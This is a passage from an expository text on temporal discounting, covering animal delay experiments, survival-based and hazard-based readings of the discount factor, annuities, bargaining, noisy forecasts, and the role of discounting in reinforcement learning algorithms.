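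Food from other sources also makes large rewards appear to lose value more slowly than small ones, and penalties more slowly than rewards. Researchers have reported both patterns in people and animals. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 units per second during a 10-second pause. A reward of 4 units that takes 10 seconds keeps 37.5 per cent of its value, while a reward of 2 units keeps only 25 per cent. The agent misses one unit of other food in both cases, which is a larger share of the smaller reward. A penalty of 4 units after the same delay keeps 62.5 per cent of its size, because the missed food adds to the loss.

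These differences should disappear if the agent earns nothing elsewhere. Sutlief and colleagues also predict that the difference between rewards and penalties will reverse if the surroundings are unpleasant on balance. An experimenter could test both predictions by changing what happens between trials.

The account is harder to apply to people waiting for money, because participants in most human experiments carry on with their lives during the delay. Sutlief and colleagues calculate that if an agent keeps earning at its usual rate while it waits, the narrow opportunity cost disappears and the value is again a/(1 + t/T). They suggest this is why people often seem more patient than animals, and cite Jimura and colleagues (2009), who found much steeper discounting when people had to sit and wait for rewards they actually received.

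But even this formula assumes that waiting for one reward postpones the next offer. Someone waiting six months for a cheque can accept other cheques in the meantime. Her position is like the animal's in the 30-second trials, where taking the earlier reward frees no time. Maximising her reward rate therefore gives her no reason to take a smaller cheque today. When Sutlief and colleagues submitted their paper, a reviewer objected that the delays in many human studies do not prevent other activities. They replied that an agent maximising its reward rate has no time preference, and that researchers should count as time preference only what remains after allowing for reward rates. By that standard, most of the impatience people show about delayed cheques still needs another explanation.

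### Animal experiments that hold trial length fixed

An experimenter can test whether animals choose early rewards to save time by adding a delay after the early reward, so that every trial is equally long and choosing early saves no time. An animal that maximises its reward rate should then always choose the larger reward.

Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) had monkeys choose between a small reward soon and a large one later. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes the design. In the standard task, the delay before the reward and the delay after it always added up to 6 seconds, and the delay after it averaged 3 seconds. In another version, the researchers set the delay after the reward at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds, whichever option the monkey chose.

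The researchers fitted a model of reward-rate maximisation to the monkey's choices, allowing for the possibility that the monkey misjudged the delay after the reward. The fitted delay, w, was shorter than the true delay, both in the standard task and across the fixed delays.

Suppose a monkey can have 2 units of juice after 1 second or 5 units after 5 seconds, and every trial lasts 6 seconds. The larger reward brings 0.83 units per second and the smaller one 0.33. A monkey that adds the same estimate w to both delays compares 2/(1 + w) with 5/(5 + w). If w is 3 seconds, it correctly chooses the larger reward. If w is 1 second, it chooses the smaller one, because 2/2 is more than 5/6.

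Many earlier experiments had found the same neglect of what happens after a reward. *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, a review of research on how animals value time, calls this finding the crucial observation against the idea that animals maximise their long-term reward rate. It adds that delays common to both options, such as the pause between trials, also did not have the predicted effect. Sutlief and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which shorter pauses made animals discount more steeply, as their formula implies. Animals may therefore respond to pauses in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

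### Misjudged delays, discounting or a rule for the wild

Monkeys that misjudge delays can be hard to tell apart from monkeys that discount. Dividing a reward by (delay + w) ranks options the same way as hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/w, and in both a delay of w seconds halves a reward's value. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that researchers typically find animals discount half of a reward's value in 1 to 5 seconds. No ordinary return on savings could explain such steep discounting, since money invested at 5 per cent a year takes about 14 years to double.

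Changing the delay after the reward helps to tell the explanations apart. If k is a fixed taste for early rewards, a longer delay after both rewards should not change k. If the monkey underestimates that delay, w should still grow as the delay grows. Sutlief and colleagues describe animals as sensitive to delays after rewards, but behaving as if those delays were much shorter than they are. This supports the explanation that the monkey misjudges the delay, although it could both misjudge delays and discount later rewards.

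*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests a reason for the misjudgement. In its model, an animal measures time more precisely when it has more control over the outcome. It has more control before the reward than afterwards, so it underestimates the delay after it. A simulation reproduced the monkeys' behaviour, but this shows only that the explanation could work.

However, evidence from *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* counts against the idea that rats simply overlook the delay after a reward. Eight rats collected rewards from a patch and could leave whenever they chose to travel to a new one. After each reward they had to wait either 3 or 12 seconds. The longer delay made trials longer, which lowered the reward rate from staying, so a rat that maximised its reward rate should have left sooner. The rats did leave sooner, by about 1.4 trials.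 They stayed too long in both conditions, but if they had underestimated the delay, they should have overstayed by more when it was 12 seconds. The researchers found no such difference, though with only eight rats they could have missed a small one.

*Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that monkeys discounted delayed rewards when choosing between single rewards, but preferred sequences of rewards that increased over time. Discounting alone could explain the second preference only if the discount factor were above 1. The monkeys may still have discounted steeply while some other bias outweighed it, but then their choices between single rewards are a poor guide to how they value later rewards in general.

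A third explanation is that animals follow a rule that works well in the wild. In one such theory, developed by Stephens and colleagues (2004), animals give priority to an option's own reward rate. An animal in the wild often meets one item of food at a time and has to decide whether to take it or keep looking. It can choose correctly by comparing the item's reward rate with the usual rate, without knowing how long it will search before the next item. The same rule can mislead the animal in a laboratory choice between two levers. L brings 0.67 units per second while the animal works for it and S brings 1, so the animal picks S even when a 10-second pause makes L better.

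Sutlief and colleagues propose a related explanation, the malapportionment hypothesis. On their reading of the evidence, animals are close to optimal when they accept or refuse a single offer but too impatient when they choose between two. They suggest that animals know the reward rates inside and outside a pursuit but give too little weight to the time outside it. For example, an animal that treats a foodless 10-second pause as 1 second compares 2/3 units per second for S with 4/7 for L, and wrongly chooses S. Offered L alone, it still correctly accepts, because L yields 0.67 units per second while it is being pursued and the pause yields nothing.

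Reviewers had reservations about this part of the paper by Sutlief and colleagues. One asked for a direct comparison with experimental data, and the researchers answered that they aimed to explain a broad pattern and that a rigorous test would need entirely new experiments. Another objected that animals do not always make good decisions about single offers, since they sometimes stay too long in a patch of food, as the rats did. The researchers replied that leaving a pursuit partway through is a different kind of decision, which they had not tried to cover. When the same reviewer called the paper's environments very simple, they added examples with several pursuits and noted that their formula can allow for variation because it uses average rewards and times. They left open how to tell whether an animal underestimates the time outside a pursuit or overestimates the time inside it.

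### People choosing between hours

Studies also suggest that people treat time differently from money. Leclerc, Schmitt and Dubé (1995) found that people tended to prefer a certain wait to a gamble between a shorter and a longer one, whereas people often gamble to avoid a certain loss of money. An uncertain wait is hard to plan around. Soman (2001) found that people were less influenced by time they had already spent on something than by money they had already spent. Neither study shows whether people care less about later hours.

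Zauberman and Lynch (2005) argued that people expect to have more spare time in the future than they have now, and that they expect this more strongly for time than for money. Someone who is busy today may agree to give a talk in three months because she expects to be less busy then. She discounts the hours the talk will take because she expects time to be less scarce, just as a person who expects to be richer can value an extra pound next year less than one today.

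Abdellaoui and colleagues tried to keep future schedules similar. They asked 101 students at HEC Paris, a business school, to consider a research job with two four-hour sessions on different dates up to a year ahead. The job paid 400 euros however long the sessions lasted and involved editing a bibliography, so the students had no reason to want longer sessions. They gained time if a session was shortened and lost time if it was lengthened. For example, they were asked whether they would rather work 2 hours less now or 3 hours less in six months.

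The researchers excluded students who would graduate within the year and chose dates that avoided holidays and exams. Some students had a 5 per cent chance that one of their choices would be carried out, while the others made only hypothetical choices. The two groups gave similar answers. All the students also chose between sums of money at different dates.

The researchers fitted a model in which the value of an additional hour or euro could change. Its discount parameter is zero for someone who does not discount and negative for someone who prefers later gains or earlier losses.

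| | Median discount parameter | Students with a negative parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining money | 0.342 | 0 of 101 |
| Gaining free time | 0.525 | 20 of 101 |
| Losing free time | 0.092 | 55 of 101 |

Most students preferred to gain free time earlier, although they could not put it in a bank, so discounting persists when the good is time. It is less clear whether they discounted time more than money. The medians in the table differ, but in the raw answers the average and median student treated delayed time and delayed money similarly. The answers about time varied much more from person to person than those about money.

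The students may have had reasons other than impatience to prefer early free time. They may have expected to be less busy later, even though the researchers chose comparable weeks. A student who gains two hours today could also use them to do next week's reading and have two hours free then, so the early hours are at least as useful to her as the later ones. This could explain why she prefers two hours today to two hours next week, but she would need a further reason to choose two hours now over three later.

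Losses of time are even harder to explain with a discount factor. Someone who gives later hours less weight should want free time early and extra work late. According to the fitted model, 45 students had both preferences. Another 19 wanted the reverse, which would fit a discount factor above 1. But 36 wanted both free time and extra work early, so no single discount factor for hours describes their choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably want to get a small loss of time over with, and that some may be trying to avoid procrastination.

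The way a schedule is described can affect which order people prefer, even when the sessions are the same. Suppose a seminar has one 2-hour session and one 3-hour session. Abdellaoui and colleagues infer that most of their students would put the short session first if the organiser described it as an hour saved from two 3-hour sessions, but would put the long one first if the organiser described it as an hour added to two 2-hour sessions.

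Students who discounted money more also tended to discount gains of free time more, with a correlation of 0.47. Abdellaoui and colleagues take this as evidence of a general impatience that is not specific to one good. Access to a bank cannot explain the choices about time, so the correlation suggests that something besides interest affects both. That could be impatience or doubt about whether the promised money and free time will arrive.

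## Discounting as the chance of surviving to the next period

Someone who doubts that a promised free afternoon will arrive has a reason to prefer one today, even though she cannot save either. On the survival reading, the doubt is about survival, and γ is the chance that the agent lasts one more period. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of not surviving until tomorrow, eleven pleasant minutes tomorrow are worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 minutes today, so it should take ten minutes today instead.

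### A random ending produces the discounted sum

Consider an agent that adds up its rewards x₀, x₁, x₂, … without discounting them. It always receives x₀. After each period, the interaction continues with probability γ and otherwise ends for good, and the agent receives nothing after the end. To receive xₜ it has to survive t times in a row, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total is therefore

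x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + γ³x₃ + … ,

which is the discounted sum.

Mansour (1999), in *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function*, a page of lecture notes, proves the same result by averaging over the possible endings. The interaction lasts exactly n periods with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹, so the expected total is

Σₙ (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹ (x₀ + x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁).

The reward xₜ appears in every term with n greater than t, and the probabilities of those terms add up to γᵗ. Collecting the terms for each reward therefore gives the discounted sum. Mansour assumes bounded rewards, which allows the infinite sum to be rearranged this way. The proof works for every policy, so the policy with the highest discounted sum also has the highest expected total.

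At γ = 0.9, for example, three payments of 10 starting now have a discounted sum of 27.1. If γ is instead the chance of surviving to each next payment, the agent gets a total of 10 with probability 0.1, 20 with probability 0.09 and 30 with probability 0.81, which averages 27.1. If the payments are money and the agent dislikes risk, it would prefer a certain 27.1 to this gamble, so the equivalence applies to an agent that cares only about the expected total.

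De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, calculates how long such an agent can expect to last. The mean number of periods after the present one is γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.95/0.05 = 19 at γ = 0.95. Adding the present period gives 20, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). A few long lifetimes raise the average, and the agent has only about an even chance of lasting another 13 periods.

On this reading, γ describes the agent's circumstances. If the agent's risk of not surviving a period falls from 5 to 1 per cent, γ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, although the agent wants the same things as before.

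### When the risk depends on what the agent does

The proof uses the same γ in every state and after every action. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives examples of endings outside an agent's control, such as someone shutting down a robot or bad weather causing an engine failure. It warns that a constant factor may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or action.

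The error can be large for a machine that can maintain itself. Suppose the machine earns 1 in each period and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down for good after each one. Maintenance would cost 0.2 a period and reduce that chance to 2 per cent. Its expected total earnings are 1/0.05 = 20 without maintenance and 0.8/0.02 = 40 with it. But if its designer leaves breakdowns out of the environment model and sets γ to 0.95, the fixed factor applies the 5 per cent risk to both policies. They then score 20 and 16, so the machine skips the maintenance.

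In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this problem in their own work on learning agents, since an agent whose policy takes it into dangerous states faces more risk. They suggest that Pitis's account of discounting, in which the factor can vary with the state and the action, may offer a way to handle the problem.

The risk can also change with time alone. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the agent or the interaction ends, given that it has lasted so far. A constant hazard rate gives γ = e^(−λ) per period, so a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.051. For human mortality, Milevsky's slides *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (2011) use the Gompertz law, under which the hazard rate grows exponentially with age. With Milevsky's figures, the rate is 0.8 per cent a year at 65, 6.7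 per cent at 85 and 32 per cent at 100. The chance of surviving one more year falls from 0.99 to 0.93 and then to 0.71, so no single γ fits the whole of old age.

### When the agent cares about what comes afterwards

A woman who plants fruit trees for her children does not lose the whole value of the fruit if she dies. Suppose she gives the fruit half as much weight if she is dead by the time her children eat it. Fruit t years from now then has weight

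γᵗ + 0.5(1 − γᵗ).

At γ = 0.95, this weight is 0.68 after 20 years, compared with 0.36 for someone who cares only about her own lifetime. The weight never falls below 0.5. If she gives the fruit full weight whether or not she lives to see it, she has no reason to discount it for her mortality.

A fixed cost of ending, such as the price of a funeral, does not cause this problem. With a constant hazard, the end eventually comes whatever she does, so she pays the cost exactly once under every plan, and their ranking does not change.

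### Counting the same risk twice

A designer can put the chance of ending into the environment model instead of the discount factor. Mansour does this by adding a "black hole" state. Every other state leads there with probability 1 − γ, and the designer multiplies all the original transition probabilities by γ. Once the agent enters the black hole, it stays there forever and receives a reward of 0 at each step. With this model, the agent should add up its rewards without discounting.

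If the designer adds the black hole and also keeps a discount factor of 0.95, a reward t periods away is weighted by 0.95ᵗ for the chance of reaching it and by another 0.95ᵗ for the delay, which gives 0.9025ᵗ in total. In the choice between 10 now and 11 next period, a 5 per cent risk of ending makes the later payoff worth 10.45, so the agent should wait. Counting the risk twice lowers this to 9.93, so the agent takes the 10. It plans as if it expected 9.3 more periods instead of 19. Discounting at the interest rate when the model already includes growth is the same kind of mistake.

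### An unknown hazard produces a hyperbolic curve

A constant hazard produces a constant discount factor only if the agent knows how high the hazard is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, pointed out that people's choices in experiments fit a hazard rate that falls as the delay gets longer, and showed that uncertainty about the hazard could explain this.

Fedus and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stranger who offers someone $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million because they doubt he will come back. If he instead offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would choose the larger sum, because a stranger who has not broken his promise by day 365 is unlikely to break it on day 366.

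The same thing happens with a patch of food that is either safe, with a 2 per cent chance of disappearing each day, or precarious, with a 50 per cent chance. If a forager thinks the two equally likely, the food has a 0.74 chance of lasting the first day. If it does, the patch is probably a safe one, so its chance of lasting the second day is 0.82. If it lasts the second day too, its chance of lasting the third is 0.88. These chances rise because the forager becomes more confident that the patch is safe, while the patch's actual risk of disappearing stays the same.

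The general derivation allows for a continuous range of hazards. Suppose the agent's belief about λ follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt) for a known λ. Averaging over the agent's belief p(λ) gives

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) p(λ) dλ = (b/(b + t))ᵃ.

The integral is easy because multiplying e^(−bλ) by e^(−λt) gives e^(−(b + t)λ), the same form with b + t in place of b. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses this formula and also gives the agent's belief after it has survived to time t. That belief is again a gamma distribution, with parameters a and b + t, so the expected hazard is a/(b + t).

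If a = 1, the gamma distribution becomes an exponential distribution with mean k = 1/b, and the survival function becomes

S(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to animals' choices. The table compares a known hazard of 0.1 a day with an unknown one whose mean is also 0.1.

| Day | Chance of surviving this long, known hazard | Chance of surviving this long, unknown hazard | Expected hazard for an agent that has survived, unknown hazard |
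|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 90 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

An agent that learns from its survival in this way keeps to its plans. With a = 1 and b = 5, the agent prefers 10 today to 11 tomorrow, because 11 × 5/6 is 9.17. It also prefers 11 on day 31 to 10 on day 30, because 11 × 5/36 (1.53) is more than 10 × 5/35 (1.43). If it is still alive on day 30, its belief has updated to b = 35, and its chance of surviving another day is 35/36. The 11 is then worth 10.69, so it still waits. It would switch to the 10 only if it ignored the 30 days it had survived and applied the original curve again. An unknown constant hazard therefore explains the shape of the curve, but not why people abandon their plans.

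The theory also leaves out any dislike of waiting. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Sozou assumes that the value of a delayed reward equals its size times the subjective probability of getting it. The theory therefore does not fit someone who trusts the stranger completely but still wants the million today.

A hyperbolic curve also doesn't keep every total finite. A steady reward of 1 per unit of time has an expected total of b/(a − 1) if a is above 1, but Schultheis and colleagues show that the total is infinite if a is 1 or less, which includes the hyperbolic case. Every positive hazard λ gives a finite expected lifetime of 1/λ, but the agent then thinks hazards near zero are likely enough to make the average lifetime infinite.

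### Teaching an agent to discount hyperbolically

Most reinforcement learning algorithms calculate the value of a state from the value of the next one, using a constant discount factor. Fedus and colleagues found a way to keep these algorithms while discounting hyperbolically. They start from

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 1, the average of γ over all values from 0 to 1 is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and in general the average of γᵗ is 1/(1 + t). A hyperbolic curve is therefore an average of many exponential ones. Their agent learns the value of each action at several discount factors and takes a weighted sum of the results.

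Fedus and colleagues also extend the random-ending result to an unknown hazard. In their model, the environment draws a hazard from an exponential distribution at the start of each episode, which the agent cannot observe. Each policy has the same value for an undiscounted agent in this environment as for a hyperbolic discounter in a safe one. A designer can therefore train an agent in a safe environment and use hyperbolic discounting to prepare it for risks it will meet later.

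They tested this in an environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i. The mean hazard was 0.05 per step, so the true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 tie for best, at 2.22. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.975 also picks path 4, but values it at 2.67. It would value path 10 at 0.80 when the true value is 1.67, so it could choose badly if the best paths were closed.

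The hyperbolic agent's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while every constant discount factor had an error of at least 0.566. The test favoured the hyperbolic agent because its belief matched the distribution that generated the hazards. When the agent assumed a mean hazard twice the true one, its error rose to 0.493. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution, its error was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 for a constant factor of 0.975.

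The researchers then added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, an established learning agent, and tested it on 19 Atari games. The modified agent outperformed the original in 14 of them. But a version that learned values at many discount factors and still acted on a single one did nearly as well. The benefit therefore seems to have come from learning the extra values, and the Atari results provide little evidence that hyperbolic discounting helps when the environment has no unknown hazard.

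### Annuities and the saver's plan

When an agent can save, the effect of a risk depends on what is at risk. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review, describes an animal whose food store a rival might raid. If a buried nut has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing, the animal should count it as 0.9 of a nut eaten now. But if the animal wants to eat a nut next month, a nut that is certain to fall from the tree next month is worth 1/0.9 = 1.11 nuts buried today. As with Fisher's figs, receiving the food later avoids a loss in storage.

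A saver who may die during the year can buy an annuity, which pays her only while she is alive. Suppose 100 people each put 100 into a pool that earns no interest, and 5 of them die during the year. The 95 survivors share the 10,000 and receive 105.26 each. This annuity is fair because the pool pays out everything it holds. In general, a fair annuity multiplies a survivor's savings by (1 + r)/γ, where r is the interest rate and γ is the chance of surviving the year.

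Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied how this affects a saver's plan. The risk of death lowers the weight on next year's utility from β to βγ, but the annuity raises the return on savings by 1/γ. The saver's condition becomes

u′(c₀) = βγ × [(1 + r)/γ] × u′(c₁) = β(1 + r)u′(c₁),

which is the condition for someone certain to survive. The table shows the plans of a person with 100 to spend over two years, logarithmic utility, β = 1 and no interest.

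| | Spending this year | Spending next year, if alive |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to survive | 50 | 50 |
| 95 per cent chance of surviving, ordinary savings | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 95 per cent chance of surviving, fair annuity | 51.3 | 51.3 |

The risk of death moves her spending towards the present if she has ordinary savings, but with the annuity she spends the same in both years, even though she still weights next year's utility by only 0.95. The annuity also lets her buy one unit of money next year, paid only if she survives, for γ/(1 + r) today.

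Milevsky's version of the model allows the hazard to change with age. Savings earn r + ξλ(t), where ξ is 0 for ordinary savings and 1 for fair annuities. With the utility function from the Ramsey rule, spending grows at the rate

(r + ξλ(t) − ρ − λ(t))/η.

If the annuity pays the full fair bonus (ξ = 1), the hazard drops out at every age, even if it is rising steeply. If the annuity pays only half the bonus, half of the hazard remains. A borrower in this model pays an interest rate of R + λ(t), where the extra λ(t) compensates lenders for the chance that she dies in debt.

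*Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality Probabilities* (2013) summarises Yaari's advice that people who do not aim to leave bequests should put all their investments into annuities rather than other assets such as bonds. Davidoff, Brown and Diamond (2003), in *Annuities and Individual Welfare*, show that this advice does not depend on exponential discounting or on fair prices. It only requires that annuities pay survivors more than ordinary investments would. But an unfairly priced annuity can be worth buying even if it does not fully cancel the effect of mortality on spending.

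A saver with a fair annuity can plan her spending as if she were certain to live, because the annuity pools people's money and gives survivors more of it. An agent that cannot save has no equivalent, because people who die cannot pass on the pleasures they would have had. The chance of dying therefore still affects how such an agent chooses between early and late pleasures.

### Breakdown and impatience in bargaining

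Replacing impatience with the risk that the game will end can change the outcome of bargaining. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for bargainers to reach agreement, wanting their payoffs sooner and fearing that the talks will break down.

Suppose two players take turns proposing how to split 1, and each player's utility equals its share. If one refuses, it makes the next proposal a period later. With impatience alone and a common discount factor δ, a player who proposes has to offer the other just as much as refusing would be worth. If the proposer keeps x, the other player could refuse, become the proposer and keep x one period later, which is worth δx. So

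x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches 0.5 to 0.5.

Suppose player 1 can leave after refusing an offer and collect 0.4 elsewhere. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, report that this option changes nothing unless it is worth more than player 1 would get by staying. Player 1 can get about 0.5 by bargaining, so player 2 can ignore a threat to leave for 0.4. If the outside payoff were 0.6, the threat would be credible, and player 2 would have to offer about 0.6.

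The outcome is different if the players are patient but each refusal carries a probability p that the talks break down. Player 1 then gets 0.4 and player 2 gets nothing. Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y its share when player 2 proposes. Each proposer again offers the other what it could expect from refusing:

y = 0.4p + (1 − p)x

1 − x = (1 − p)(1 − y).

The solution is x = [1 + 0.4(1 − p)]/(2 − p). If p is 0.1, player 1 gets 0.716 when it proposes and 0.684 when player 2 proposes. As p approaches zero, both of player 1's shares approach 0.7, so player 2's share approaches 0.3.

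Player 1 gets more because it loses less if bargaining breaks down. It would still get 0.4, while player 2 would get nothing, so player 2 gives up more to avoid the risk. In effect, the players set aside 0.4 for player 1 and split the remaining 0.6 equally. When leaving is optional, player 1 would never choose to leave and take the 0.4, so player 2 has no reason to offer more because of it.

If player 1's outside payoff is zero, the two versions give the same answer whenever 1 − p = δ. For example, a breakdown probability of 0.1 has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, and the first proposer gets 0.526 in both versions. With an outside payoff of 0.4, the two versions are no longer equivalent, because player 1 now receives something if the talks break down.

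The 1986 paper connects both results to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. An analyst has to choose the right disagreement payoffs. If the players are impatient, these are the payoffs from never agreeing, which are zero for both here, so the solution maximises x(1 − x) and gives x = 0.5. If the players fear a breakdown, they are the payoffs after it, so the solution maximises (x − 0.4)(1 − x) and gives x = 0.7.

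When impatience is the only reason to settle early, the more patient player also gets a larger share. If player 1 has a discount rate of 5 per cent and player 2 has one of 10 per cent, player 1's share in the limit is 10/(5 + 10), or two-thirds. When the risk of breakdown is the only reason to settle early, neither player discounts, so differences in patience no longer affect bargaining power.

### A patient agent with noisy forecasts

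An agent may also appear to discount because it cannot see far ahead. In *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022), the agent gives utility at every date the same weight and is certain to receive it, but does not know exactly how good a future event will be. It imagines the event and gets a noisy signal,

sₜ = uₜ + εₜ,

where uₜ is the true utility and εₜ is random error. The agent also knows that events of this kind have a mean utility of μ and a variance of σᵤ². It combines the two sources of information using Bayes' rule. If the variance of the error is σ²t, so that it grows in proportion to the delay, the agent's best estimate is

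μ + D(t)(sₜ − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/σᵤ².

When μ is zero, the average estimate is D(t)uₜ, which looks like hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.1, an event worth 3 seems worth 1.5 on average when it is 10 periods away. The agent distrusts its distant forecasts, so it moves them towards the usual value for such events. Gabaix and Laibson show that a researcher who assumed the agent knew the true utilities would estimate D(t) as the agent's discount function.

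Their example is a driver who sees a pothole ahead. She would lose 2 by swerving and 4 by hitting the pothole, but the usual loss from a pothole is about 1. If the error has a variance of 9 and the damage from potholes has a variance of 1, she expects, on average, a payoff of −1 + (−4 + 1)/10 = −1.3 from staying on course. She therefore hits the pothole, even though she cares fully about what will happen a few seconds later.

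If μ is not zero, the agent can also value an event more when it is further away. With μ = 1 and α = 0.1, an event worth 0.5 seems worth 0.75 on average when it is 10 periods away, because the agent moves its forecast up towards the mean. Gabaix and Laibson expect μ to often be close to zero, partly because good and bad events are both common.

This agent may plan to wait for a larger reward and then choose a smaller one when it becomes available, but it would not pay to bind itself to the original plan, because its later choice uses better information. The model can also produce a constant discount factor, but only if the variance of the error grows exponentially with the delay, which Gabaix and Laibson call a heroic assumption.

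If the model is right, people and animals will seem more patient when they can forecast better. Gabaix and Laibson cite Blanchard and Hayden (2015), who found that monkeys appeared to discount by 10 per cent a second in an abstract choice task but very little in a foraging task with similar timing. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people who had an hour to think before dividing work between the present and a later date chose more patiently. This is harder to explain as a change in survival risk, because an hour of thought does not make anyone more likely to be alive for the later work. People with higher scores on intelligence tests also tend to have lower measured discount rates, but this is weaker evidence, since they may also be better at comparing an experimenter's payments with outside interest rates.

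## Discounting as a mathematical convenience

A designer may set γ below 1 even for an agent that is patient, certain to survive and able to forecast perfectly, because discounting makes the agent's problem easier to solve. It keeps total reward finite, gives the standard algorithms a single answer to converge on, and makes estimates from experience less noisy. On this reading, γ is a setting of the calculation, though it can still change what the agent does.

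### Finite totals

Suppose one policy earns 1 in every period for ever and another earns 2. Both totals are infinite, so adding up rewards doesn't show that the second policy is better. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and 20. More generally, if no single reward is larger than r_max, no discounted total can be larger than

r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1 − γ).

If a task always ends within a fixed number of steps, its total reward is finite even without discounting (γ = 1).

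### One answer from any starting guess

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It recalculates the value of each state s from the reward available there and the current estimate of what comes next:

new V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state).

The simplest case has one state and one action, which earns a reward of 1 each period. The update is then V ← 1 + γV.

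| Number of updates | γ = 0.9, first guess 0 | γ = 0.9, first guess 100 | γ = 1, first guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 82.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 75.6 | 3 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 10.46 | 50 |

At γ = 0.9, both estimates approach the true value of 10 because each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. At γ = 1, the estimate rises by 1 with each update and never converges, because no number satisfies V = 1 + V. If the reward were 0 instead of 1, every number would satisfy V = V, so the estimate would stay at its initial value.

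Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that with many states, one update multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of guesses by at most γ. There can therefore be only one solution. If there were two, an update would have to shrink the gap between them while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

The guarantee weakens as γ rises. In the one-state example, cutting the error to 1 per cent of its original size takes 44 updates at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives the finite total and the contraction as the mathematical advantages of discounting.

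### Less noise, more bias

An agent that learns from experience has to estimate values from random samples. Suppose it compares two actions that differ only in that the first earns 1 more straight away, and that every reward includes independent random noise with a variance of 1. The variance of one sampled total is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²),

which is 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and 50.3 at γ = 0.99. The agent therefore needs almost ten times as many trials at 0.99 to see which action is better, because the noise from distant rewards hides the difference.

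If the first action instead earns its extra 1 after 50 steps, the lower factor gives that extra reward a weight of 0.005, compared with 0.61 at γ = 0.99, so the agent can hardly detect it. More generally, Dewanto and Gallagher, citing Baxter and Bartlett (2001), say that raising γ towards 1 makes estimates of how to improve a policy noisier but less biased.

### Three paths and two switching points

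In the three-path example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the paths earn 2, 10 and 11 per step, starting at steps 2, 5 and 6 if the first step is step 0. Their discounted totals are

2γ²/(1 − γ), 10γ⁵/(1 − γ) and 11γ⁶/(1 − γ).

The first two are equal when 2γ² = 10γ⁵, so γ³ = 1/5 and γ ≈ 0.585. The second and third are equal when 10γ⁵ = 11γ⁶, so γ = 10/11 ≈ 0.909.

| γ | First path | Second path | Third path | Best |
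|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | First |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.3 | Second |
| 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 | Second |
| 0.95 | 36.1 | 154.8 | 161.7 | Third |

All four factors keep the total finite and make the update a contraction, so neither advantage is a reason to choose one factor over another. The third path starts one step later, makes up the lost 10 units over its first ten steps, and then pulls ahead of the second path by one more unit at every step. An agent that runs for years with a factor of 0.9 would therefore give up a great deal of reward because its designer chose that factor to speed up training.

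### Discounting that belongs to the problem

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish inherent from artificial discounting. Discounting is inherent in environments where γ represents a feature of the problem, such as an interest rate, a preference for early rewards or a chance that the process ends at random. It is artificial where γ is part of the solution method instead.

The same discount factor can be right in one role and wrong in the other. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. A robot starts at position 0 and has to reach position 5, and a step from position n costs n + 1. Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and the robot incurs no cost after that. It can also push against the wall at 0 for ever, at a cost of 1 per step.

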